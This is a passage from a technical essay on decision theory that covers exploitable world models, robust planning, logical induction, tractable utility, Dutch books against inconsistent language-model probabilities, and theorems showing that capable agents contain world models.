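The formula is exact because a pair of models can reach its limit. Suppose a machine has two buttons that each earn 1 per step while it works. One is harmless, and the other has a 0.01 probability of breaking the machine at each press. The agent confuses the two. At H = 11, the harmless button is worth 11 and the other 10, but the agent believes the reverse, so both gaps are exactly 1. At any longer horizon, they exceed 1.

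In most models, the largest inversion is far below the limit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives two examples with γ = 0.9, both found by computer search. In one, δ was 0.81 and the largest inversion was 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. In the other, δ was lower, at 0.64, but the largest inversion was 4.35, against a limit of 8.52. So when an agent plans beyond the safe horizon, δ no longer rules out a large inversion, but there may not be one.

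### From a wrong ranking to a loss

The theorem proves only that a wrong ranking exists, and the agent acts on it only if the overrated policy has the highest predicted value. As with reward errors, searching for the highest predicted value makes this more likely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that give high values to sequences of events that could never succeed in reality. For instance, in a simulated maze, an agent whose model lets it pass through a wall will plan to take that shortcut.

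How often this happens in practice varies. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual rewards on a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum and found only small differences, which it attributes to looking only a few steps ahead and replanning after every step.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found that a model's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness for long plans. The paper tested three versions of a learned model, whose single-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven, on a task called TwoRoom. More accurate versions planned better for nearby goals, but for distant goals the least accurate version was the best by a wide margin, and the other two did worse than random actions. One possible explanation is that a model with a low average error on recorded data can still make large errors in the situations a planner seeks out. The safe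 horizon depends on the largest error, δ, which can't be calculated from the average. Three versions on one task are too few to establish how common the pattern is.

To profit, an opponent must also know where the model is wrong and control something the agent wants. If he owned the right to run the machine fast, he could charge the owner almost 2.47 for it, because the owner expects running fast to be worth 2.47 more than running slow. The owner would then lose almost 3.21 on average, which is the charge plus the 0.74 he loses by running the machine fast.

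This is not a sure loss, since the machine may happen to run for a long time. The opponent also cannot repeat it indefinitely. The owner accepts no trade that lowers Ĵ, so with all fees counted in the plans' values, the true value J falls by at most 2B in total, however many plans he swaps before the machine starts.

### Wrong beliefs about other players

Other players are part of an agent's environment, so a wrong belief about how they behave is also a model error. This error is particularly dangerous because an opponent may have encouraged it.

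*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) starts with the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Tossing a fair coin guarantees her an average of 0 whatever the opponent does. If she always plays heads because she believes that he does, she wins 1 every time if she is right, but loses 1 every time if he always plays tails.

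She can compromise by acting on her belief with probability λ and tossing a coin otherwise. Li and colleagues measure how far her average result falls short of the 1 she could have won by knowing his strategy. They call the shortfall when her belief is right the missed opportunity. The risk is the largest possible shortfall when her belief may be wrong.

| Trust λ | Result if he plays heads | Result if he plays tails | Missed opportunity | Risk |
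|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The missed opportunity is 1−λ and the risk is 1+λ, and no strategy does better on both. To miss at most 1−λ when she rightly expects heads, she has to play heads with probability at least (1+λ)/2. If he plays tails instead, she gets at most −λ on average, which is at least 1+λ short of the best result.

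If the player cannot rule out any strategy for the opponent, the same trade-off holds for fair games in general, with both quantities multiplied by the largest possible payoff. Li and colleagues prove that no better trade-off is possible in some games. Their upper limit on the risk falls if the player can narrow down the strategies the opponent might be using.

The paper's upper and lower limits on risk are far apart for games that last many steps. At γ = 0.9, the upper limit on risk is more than 100 times the largest one-step reward, although no strategy can fall short of the best by more than 20 times that reward. To illustrate the trade-off in a longer game, the paper also simulates a ranger who protects elephants from six types of poacher, using records of real elephant movements.

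If a player in matching pennies assigns probability r to her belief being right, and her opponent is otherwise sure to play tails, her average result is λ(2r−1). To maximise it, she should trust the belief fully (λ = 1) if r is above 1/2 and ignore it (λ = 0) if r is below 1/2. An intermediate λ makes sense if she also cares about the worst case or doubts r itself. She has reason to doubt r when her opponent can influence what she believes, for example by playing heads when the stakes are small and switching to tails when they rise.

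An adversary can also corrupt an agent's beliefs about the rest of the world. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study a learner that must find the best of several actions. It sees a supposed expert's results but not the expert's actions, and it assumes the expert always takes the best action. If the expert makes only occasional mistakes, the learner can still work out the truth, but more slowly. If the expert is hostile and picks misleading actions often enough, the learner becomes "confidently wrong", and its total loss grows in proportion to time.

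The proposed defence is for the learner to estimate the expert's policy along with everything else. This assumes that the expert can choose misleading actions but cannot fake their results. The learner also has to approximate, because the exact calculation usually takes too much computing power.

### Planning with a doubtful model

An agent that knows its model may be wrong can look less far ahead, plan for the worst case, or avoid situations where its predictions are uncertain.

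Looking less far ahead gives errors less time to compound. Suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.99, so running the machine slowly forever is worth 60. He could instead spend ten steps upgrading it, earning nothing meanwhile, after which it would earn 1 per step and never break. He thinks the upgrade is safe and values it at 90.4, but each of the ten steps has a 10% chance of ruining the machine. The upgrade is therefore worth only 31.5, and he loses 28.5 by choosing it. If he planned with a discount factor of 0.9, he would value slow running at 6 and the upgrade at 3.5, and would make the right choice. However, he would also refuse an upgrade that really was safe, and lose 30.4.

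In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed that when an agent estimates its model from data, planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy. With a longer horizon, more policies could turn out to be optimal under the estimated model, so the agent can more easily pick one that looks good only because of chance errors in the data. *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best horizon grows as the agent collects more data. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent cannot fully observe its situation.

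Planning over a shorter horizon can also lead to worse choices. The original owner, who puts the breakdown probability at 0.02, prefers fast running at any horizon below about 34, so shortening his horizon from 10 does not help. Even with the correct probability of 0.1, he would wrongly choose fast running at a horizon below 7.7, because most of the loss from a breakdown comes later.

Experiments with learned models show both effects. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps a program looked ahead on four simulated control tasks. The best number was between 6 and 14 on every task. At 20 steps, results on three of the four were 9% to 86% worse than at the program's usual setting of 6, and planning took three to five times as long. The program observes the real state and plans again after every step, so its prediction errors build up only within a single plan. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error*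 (2019) lets the agent plan further ahead in states where its model is more accurate. The agent learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with, but it has to learn where its own model fails.

In worst-case planning, the agent considers a set of possible models and picks the policy whose lowest value across the set is highest. Researchers call this a robust Markov decision process. Suppose the owner knows only that the breakdown probability is between 0.02 and 0.15. At 0.15, fast running is worth 4.26, so he chooses slow running, which is worth 6 for certain. If the true model is in the set, the agent does at least as well as its worst-case value. But if the true probability is 0.02, slow running is worth 2.47 less than fast running. Widening the set makes the guarantee safer but may increase what he gives up. Tossing a coin in matching pennies applies the same remedy to an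 opponent, and it earns nothing from an opponent who plays badly.

The remaining remedy penalises plans that rely on parts of the model based on little data. If the owner has rarely run the machine fast, he could subtract 0.3 from the reward for each fast step. Fast running would then be worth 5.93, just below slow running, even with his breakdown estimate of 0.02.

Kearns and Singh used an extreme version of this idea. Their agent treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough. It then plans as if leaving the known states led to a dead end that gives no reward. Since rewards are never negative, this assumption can only make a plan look worse than it is. MOReL, a 2020 method for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, also puts dead ends where the model is uncertain.

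An agent that always avoids uncertain situations never finds out whether they are good. Kearns and Singh's agent therefore makes a second plan, which aims to leave the known states as quickly as possible, and follows it when the cautious plan is not good enough. An agent that learns only from fixed data cannot do this. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, object that penalties limit exploration and generalisation, which are the main reasons for using a model. Penalties also depend on the agent knowing where its model is unreliable, so the learner that a hostile expert has made confidently wrong would apply no penalty where it most needed one.

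Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the model instead. They show a judge two imagined sequences of events, ask which is more realistic, and adjust the model to make the chosen one more likely. They concentrate the questions where the model is most uncertain. In a simulated 10 × 10 maze, 1,600 answers raised the share of moves that the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. Spreading the questions evenly raised it only to 93.2%.

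Each such answer carries little information, however. A model trained from scratch needed about a million of them to match what it could learn from 1,000 observed moves. The answers came from a program that knew the true rules of the maze, so the experiments do not test how well people would do. They also measured the accuracy of the model's predictions but did not test whether an agent chose better plans with the repaired model.

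## Can an agent with limited computing power be safe from exploitation?

To obey the laws of probability exactly, an agent has to be right about all of mathematics. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, then this follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) points out that a coherent agent must then be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

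An agent that has not computed the digit will sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 0.10. If it prices bets at these probabilities, the prices add up to 1, so an opponent who knows nothing else finds no Dutch book. An opponent who has computed the digit can buy a bet on the correct digit for 0.10 and collect 1, and it is logically impossible for him to lose. In mathematics, a loss to a better-informed opponent can therefore also be a sure loss, because the opponent's extra information comes only from extra computing time.

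### Utility functions that a fast agent can maximise

Limited computing time restricts an agent's utilities as well as its probabilities. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) studies an agent that makes n decisions together, such as how much to buy of each of n products. If each decision has two options, a list of the options has 2n entries, but there are 2ⁿ ways to pick one option for each decision. Camara counts a way of choosing as tractable if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the list. This standard, called polynomial time, is generous, since many polynomial-time programs are still too slow to use.

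Suppose you can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each kind of fruit, you choose a ticket that delivers it on heads or one that delivers it on tails, and a single coin toss decides all the tickets. Choosing heads for one fruit and tails for another guarantees you something to eat. If you consider each fruit separately, the two tickets look equally good, so you may choose heads for every fruit and have a 50% chance of going hungry.

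With one coin the solution is obvious, but Camara shows that it becomes hard to find when there are many possible events and each ticket delivers in some of them. Choosing the tickets that leave the fewest events without fruit is then as hard as satisfying as many conditions as possible from a list of the form "this or that", a standard problem in logic. Each fruit corresponds to a statement that can be true or false, and each event to a condition. One of the fruit's two tickets delivers in the events whose conditions are satisfied if the statement is true, and the other in those whose conditions are satisfied if it is false. A program that always found the best tickets in polynomial time would solve every such logic problem in polynomial time, which would prove that P = NP. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed that P ≠ NP.

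If P ≠ NP, the same holds for every utility function that treats the decisions as interchangeable, unless the function is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision. For example, an investor who cares only about total income can maximise expected utility in polynomial time on all such problems only if she is indifferent to risk, because no other function of the total splits into separate terms.

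More utility functions are tractable if the decisions are not interchangeable. For example, someone's need for petrol, snow boots or swimsuits may depend on which city they live in, but not on whether they buy the other two. They can plan their purchases for each city and then choose the city. Camara's general condition uses a graph with a point for each decision and a line between any two decisions whose effects on utility do not separate. The largest set of points, all joined to each other, that can be made by deleting points and merging neighbouring ones may grow no faster than the logarithm of n. Under a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, a utility function that fails this condition is intractable.

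### Obeying the axioms or approximating the goal

An agent with an intractable goal can obey the axioms for a simpler utility function, or it can approximate its real goal with a rule that breaks them. A construction in Camara's proof shows how badly the agent can do by its real goal if it takes the first option.

Suppose an agent's goal is the square root of its total payment, and it faces 100 decisions and 102 equally likely events. In each decision, the "spread" option pays 1 in one event, which is different for every decision. The "crowded" option pays 1 in each of the last two events, whatever the decision.

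| Rule | What it chooses | Average result, 100 decisions | Average result, 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise a sum of separate utilities | Crowded every time | 0.196 | 0.020 |
| Greedy rule | Crowded once, then spread | 0.990 | 0.9999 |

The first agent always prefers the crowded option because it yields a payoff twice as often. It ends up with a total of 100 in each of two events and nothing in the other 100. The greedy rule takes the decisions in order and picks whichever option adds most to the goal, as if all later decisions would yield nothing. After one crowded option, a second would add only 0.41 in each of two events, while a spread option would add 1 in a new event. In this example, the greedy rule happens to find the best possible combination.

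Camara proves that the greedy rule gets at least half of the best possible result for any goal that has diminishing returns and never falls as payments rise. For many of these goals, including the square root, no agent that obeys the axioms and chooses in polynomial time can guarantee any fixed share of the best result as the number of decisions grows. The second result again assumes a somewhat stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

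The greedy rule violates continuity, because it treats each decision as infinitely more important than the next. Violating continuity alone need not expose an agent to a sure loss, as the example of stochastic leximin illustrates. Camara also describes a rule that computes both the axiom-obeying choice and the greedy choice and takes the better one. This rule never does worse than the axiom-obeying agent and guarantees half of the best result, but no single utility function fits its choices. Camara does not examine whether an exploiter could profit from that.

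All these theorems concern rules that must work for every problem of this kind, however many decisions it contains. For any particular problem, an agent could have memorised the best answer. But the table still shows that a consistent agent can do badly. The agent that always takes the crowded option is a perfect expected utility maximiser, so the usual money pumps do not work on it, yet it gets only a fifth of what it could have had.

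### Prices that no fast trader can beat forever

Garrabrant and colleagues look for a standard that a limited agent can meet by keeping the idea of a Dutch book but restricting the exploiter. Every day, the agent posts a price for each mathematical claim, and a bet on a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. A slow theorem prover publishes proofs over time. The exploiter is a trader, a program that decides what to buy and sell at the posted prices, and its computing time on day n can grow only polynomially with n.

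Many bets will be unsettled on any given day, so the definition values a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to claims that is consistent with the theorems proved so far and the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the agent if the trader's net worth never falls below some fixed amount under any of these assignments but can rise without limit. The agent is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

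Suppose the agent always prices a bet on "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one bet a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so the agent fails the standard. If the agent instead raised the price to $1 after day 1,000, the trader's profit would stop growing at $500, and this trader would not show that the agent had failed.

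A trader can also profit from claims that nobody will ever prove. Suppose neither of two claims can be proved, but the prover shows that at least one is true. If the agent sells $1 bets on them for 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 50 cents, and together they are worth at least $1.

### How to construct the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm simulates the traders and sets prices so that the traders, even combined, cannot exploit it.

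1. List every polynomial-time trader, by pairing every program with every possible time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day. One more trader joins the market each day.
2. Copy each trader with a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down any trade that could make a copy lose more than its budget.
3. Pool all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the pool's losing traders can never cost it more than $2. If any trader could win without limit, so could the pool.
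4. Choose prices at which the pool cannot win. Imagine raising the price of whatever the pool would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell. If the pool's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices needs no adjustment. At those prices the pool buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the pool gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n.

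Over all days, the pool gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so no trader on the list can win without limit.

Individual traders can still win a great deal. The paper does not state a limit on their winnings, but one follows from the construction. The pool gains less than $1 and its other members lose at most $2, so from day k onwards the copy of trader k with budget b must win less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 20th trader on a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million.

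There is also no useful limit on how long the losses can last. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable claim and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any claim is provable, which no program can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation an agent needs for a given task.

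The guarantee does not cover traders with more computing time. Suppose that on day n the agent has to price a bet that pays $1 if the 2ⁿ-th binary digit of π is 1, and that no polynomial-time trader can predict these digits better than chance. The prices will then approach 50 cents. A trader with enough time to compute each digit can buy the winning side for about 50 cents, collect $1 once the digit is proved, and keep doing this forever.

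A logical inductor's prices become coherent in the long run. Each price settles on a final value, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high, and these final prices obey the laws of probability. The gap between today's price and the price the agent expects to post later also shrinks towards zero. An opponent exploits this gap with the three trades around a weather forecast.

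### From prices to decisions

Maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's prices as probabilities fails, because the agent never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Bets about the options it rejects therefore never settle.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which even unlimited computing power does not help. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose A in this situation, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows it will choose A, B is worth 1 and it should choose B. If it knows it will choose B, B is worth 0 and it should choose A. So no agent can know what it will choose, know the value of both options and always choose the better one without randomising.

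Their theory therefore never asks what a rejected option would have paid. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward for it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher than its rewards on average.
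- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between the promised and actual rewards in these tests must grow without limit.

Suppose that in round t the agent can either take a known sum x or make a bet that pays 1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly x. The sum always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis also survives every long series of tests, as do hypotheses with promises even closer to 0.5. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger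 of 0.5 and x, and by the first condition the agent must actually earn that much on average. This requires it to almost always bet when x is below 0.5 and take the sum when x is above 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis recommends a choice, promises a reward for it, and bids up to that amount, limited by the money in its account. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses its bid as the estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so even a bankrupt hypothesis can eventually bid again.

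The agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most the total of these allowances. The paper suggests, for example, an allowance of 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. These allowances add up to about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds, so the agent overestimates its reward by at most about 0.0123 per round on average. We can't tell from this bound when the agent will start to choose well.

If the agent can always quickly identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as immunity to schemes that extract money. When given the self-referring offer, the agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time.

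An agent's average loss per round can shrink towards zero while its total loss grows without limit. For example, the theorem would allow the agent to choose option B in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and lose 0.5 each time. After a million rounds it would have lost 500, an average of 0.0005 per round. By contrast, a logical inductor's total losses to any one polynomial-time trader with a fixed budget are limited.

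The theory also considers only the current round's reward. Suppose the agent chooses between 0.6 and 0.5 in every odd-numbered round. Taking 0.6 makes the next round's reward 0, and taking 0.5 makes it 1. The agent learns to take 0.6 and averages 0.3 per round, although always taking 0.5 would average 0.75. An exploiter who can arrange later rounds in this way can profit from the agent without contradicting the theorem.

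Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the agent needs more computing time than it allows the hypotheses it tests, although the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes. They leave open whether an agent that met a modified version of their standard would also be coherent in the way that logical inductors are.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) develops an older approach, which is to find the best program that a given machine can run. This approach doesn't rely on guarantees that hold only in the long run, but finding the best program is usually hard.

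### Books of limited size

Another way to restrict the exploiter is to limit how many bets he can combine. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) allows books of at most k bets whose stakes add up to 1. The claims must fit a known pattern, such as a claim and its negation (k = 2) or two claims and their conjunction (k = 3). Dragonevskiy proves that the largest sure profit from such books equals the largest violation of coherence within any permitted group of claims. A group's violation is the distance between its prices and the nearest coherent prices for those claims alone.

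Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each vote yes or no. An agent gives a probability of 0.90 to each of these claims:

- Ann and Ben vote differently.
- Ben and Cal vote differently.
- Cal and Ann vote differently.

For any two of the claims, every combination of true and false is possible, so an opponent can't guarantee a profit by betting on only two. But at most two of the three claims can be true. If the opponent sells the agent a third of a bet on each, the agent pays 0.90 in total and gets back at most 0.67, so it loses at least 0.23. The nearest coherent price for each claim is 0.67, which is also 0.23 below the agent's price.

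Inconsistencies that involve more claims can be harder to find. Suppose five people sit in a circle and cast yes-or-no votes, and the agent gives each pair of neighbours a 0.90 chance of voting differently. No book of four or fewer bets on these claims guarantees a profit against the agent. But at most four of the five claims can be true, so a book of five equal bets does. If the bets' possible payouts total 1, the agent pays 0.90 for them and gets back at most 0.80, a loss of at least 0.10.

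For any fixed k, an agent can check every group of k claims in polynomial time. With 100 claims, for example, there are 161,700 groups of three. Checking whether all the prices are coherent together is NP-complete, so no program can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. An agent with limited computing power can therefore protect itself against Dutch books that involve only a few claims, but probably not against every Dutch book.

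### Language models that change their prices

A language model learns to predict text, and Dragonevskiy proves that even perfect predictions can be exploitable. Suppose two authors write equal amounts of the training text. One always asserts a certain claim and the other always denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and the second only 20% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly will give the following probabilities:

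| | Formal question | Casual question |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Its negation | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The prices in each column are coherent. But an exploiter can buy a bet on the claim for 0.20 by asking casually, then sell the same bet for 0.80 by asking formally. He keeps 0.60, or 0.30 per unit staked, whether or not the claim is true. More training text or a larger model would not help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

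Formal writing is evidence about which author is speaking, so one could object that the model has made no mistake. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that a user's choice of wording is no evidence about whether the claim is true. The model's probabilities are correct as predictions of what the text's author would say, but they become exploitable when someone uses them as probabilities that the claim is true. The theorem covers only models trained purely to predict text, whereas developers usually train chatbots further.

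Dragonevskiy tested four such chatbots, all small by current standards, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Within a single question format, the median sure profit was at most 0.024 per unit staked, below the 0.05 threshold he had set in advance for calling the problem important. A later analysis compared yes/no questions in Russian with true/false questions in English. The average sure profit across the two formats ranged from 0.02 to 0.15, depending on the model.

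The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities. But when asked which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer, it gave nearly certain answers that contradicted each other. The median profit from betting against it was 0.43 for mountains and 0.48 for rivers, where the maximum for a two-bet book of this kind is 0.50.

Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model against an exploiter. In the first experiment, some runs made the model more consistent but no longer accurate. Sometimes it gave every claim a probability of about 0.5, so the exploiter could win nothing but the model's answers were useless. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities largely solved this. The average profit across formats fell to 0.041, compared with 0.116 for a model trained only on the facts, and the model answered 85% of new factual questions correctly, compared with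 83%. With the accuracy penalty but no exploiter, the profit across formats did not fall.

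## Does good performance require an accurate internal model?

With γ = 0.9, always running the machine slowly is the best policy whenever a fast step breaks it with probability above about 0.074. If the true probability is 0.1, an owner who believes it is 0.8, or who has never thought about it, can do just as well as one who knows it. Success at a single task is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. An agent that succeeds at many different tasks has to know more, and several theorems limit how wrong its model can be.

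### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps some outcome steady while conditions change, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcome, which is lower when the outcome varies less. They proved that, among the regulators that minimise this entropy, the simplest always take the same action in the same state of the system. They called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

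The proof is short. Suppose that in some state a regulator alternates randomly between two actions that lead to different outcomes. Taking the action with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator was not the best possible. If both actions lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random is needless complexity.

This is a very weak notion of a model. A blackout blind that is always shut keeps a room equally dark whatever the weather. Because it takes the same action in every state, it counts as a model of the weather, even though it carries no information about it. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's state directly, and that the state and the action together determine the outcome. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the second of these assumptions.

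*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which an agent must store a model. Suppose an agent sees the sky in the morning and cannot look again. In the evening someone offers it a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price that could be anything between 0 and 1. If one morning sky implies a 60% chance of rain and another implies 70%, the agent has to remember which it saw, because at a price of 0.65 it should buy only if it saw the second. If two skies imply the same chance, an agent that stores as little as possible won't distinguish them. What it stores is therefore equivalent to the probability of rain given what it saw. The theorem applies to any agent that chooses perfectly and stores as little as possible, provided that any two different sets of probabilities call for different choices in at least one of the problems it might face.

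Wentworth calls results of this type selection theorems. They identify what kind of agent natural selection, training or a market would favour in a broad class of environments. But his theorem covers only perfect agents. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, asked for approximate versions and suggested three.

- An agent that obeys weakened versions of the expected utility axioms should be close to an expected utility maximiser. Chambers and Echenique have since proved this for agents that weaken independence but keep transitivity.
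- An agent that departs from the Kelly rule should fall behind one that follows it, at a rate that depends on the size of the departure. The Kelly rule is to stake whatever share of one's wealth makes its logarithm grow fastest on average. For identical, independent bets, a short calculation settles the question. If each bet wins an amount equal to the stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses the stake, the rule is to stake 20%, and the logarithm grows by 0.020 per bet on average. An agent that stakes 10% manages only 0.015, so in the long run it almost surely falls further and further behind.
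- An approximately optimal regulator should approximately model its environment. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 answer this for agents that pursue many goals, though not for a regulator with only one.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in a Markov decision process without rewards. The agent can see its current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Given a goal, it chooses each action deterministically, based on the goal and the history so far.

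The simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. More complex goals combine several of these in sequence or as alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate f at depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − f) times the best possible chance.

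Suppose we want to find the probability p that a fast step breaks the machine, and an operator will pursue any goal we set. To meet the theorem's conditions, let the operator also be able to repair the machine. We ask for either of two things:

- Start with a slow step, then see at most k breakdowns in the next 50 fast steps.
- Start with a fast step, then see more than k breakdowns in the 50 fast steps after it.

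The opening step only shows which option the operator has chosen. The operator cannot influence how many breakdowns occur, so the better choice depends only on p and k. If p = 0.1, the options have these chances of success:

| k | At most k | More than k | Perfect operator picks | Operator with f = 0.5 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | More than k | More than k |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 | More than k | Either |
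| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k | Either |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.23 | At most k | At most k |

We raise k from 0 until the operator first picks "at most k", and divide that k by 50. The perfect operator switches at k = 5, which gives the correct estimate of 0.10. The operator with a failure rate of 0.5 switches at 4, 5 or 6, which gives 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. We only need to observe the operator's first step, so we don't have to look inside it or let it finish a task.

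Each attempt involves two simple goals, a fast step and the required result, and the opening step adds one more. Fifty attempts therefore need a depth of 101. Richens and colleagues prove that for any transition probability p, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−f)) ).

The reason is that the number of breakdowns rarely strays far from its mean. If the operator switched more than 1/√(1−f) standard deviations from the mean, it would be picking an option so unlikely to succeed that its failure rate would exceed f. For p = 0.1, the limits on the error are:

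| Depth n | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.134 | 0.190 | 0.424 |
| 101 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.134 |
| 1,001 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.042 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible at depth 1,001 has the same error limit as a perfect agent at depth 101. For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. When the failure rate is close to zero, the error shrinks faster than the formula implies, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

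Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though the theorem gave no guarantee for any of these agents, since each failed completely at some goals. However, the agents planned with an explicit learned model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to exist, but it does not test whether agents built without an explicit model also contain a model.

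### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

At depth 1, the formula divides by zero and so gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give one for an agent that pursues only immediate results. For example, to have the machine working after the next step, an operator only needs to know that slow steps are safer than fast ones, whether fast steps break it 2% or 90% of the time.

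The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and any pattern of choices is consistent with any value of p. Longer goals reveal more because they let us compare an event with its absence. Even a goal with a single attempt, which has depth 3, shows whether p is above or below one half if the operator is perfect.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a more efficient comparison. We can ask the operator to choose between a breakdown on the next fast step and no breakdown in the next s fast steps. If p = 0.1, the chance of no breakdown is 0.109 for s = 21 and 0.098 for s = 22, so a perfect operator switches at 22. We can then infer that p is between 0.099 and 0.103, using goals of depth 45 at most. Each goal has only two alternatives, whereas "at most 4 breakdowns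 in 50" covers more than 250,000 different sequences of results. The error now shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

### Agents that randomise

An operator who knows nothing about the machine can toss a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" and succeed half the time, because exactly one of them comes true. The best possible chance of success is never more than 1, so this operator's failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5. Cifuentes proves that whenever the failure rate is below 0.5, one can recover p by asking the same questions of an agent that randomises, although the error limit is looser.

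Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows randomising, and assumes only that the agent does well on average. The proof reduces every prediction to a bet for or against some event. Suppose the event has probability 0.8, and the agent takes the wrong side with probability w = 0.1. It succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, when it could have had 0.80. Its regret, the shortfall as a share of the best possible result, is 0.06/0.80 = 7.5%. In general, if the event's probability differs from one half by g,

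regret = w × 4g/(1 + 2g).

Low regret therefore limits w. If the agent's regret on this bet is at most 3%, it takes the wrong side at most 4% of the time. On an event with probability 0.51, the same regret would let it take the wrong side up to 76% of the time, because the two sides are almost equally likely to win.

The argument also applies to average regret. Suppose an agent's regret averages 3% over many bets, and half of those bets concern events with a probability of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. The agent takes the wrong side in at most 8% of the bets in that half.

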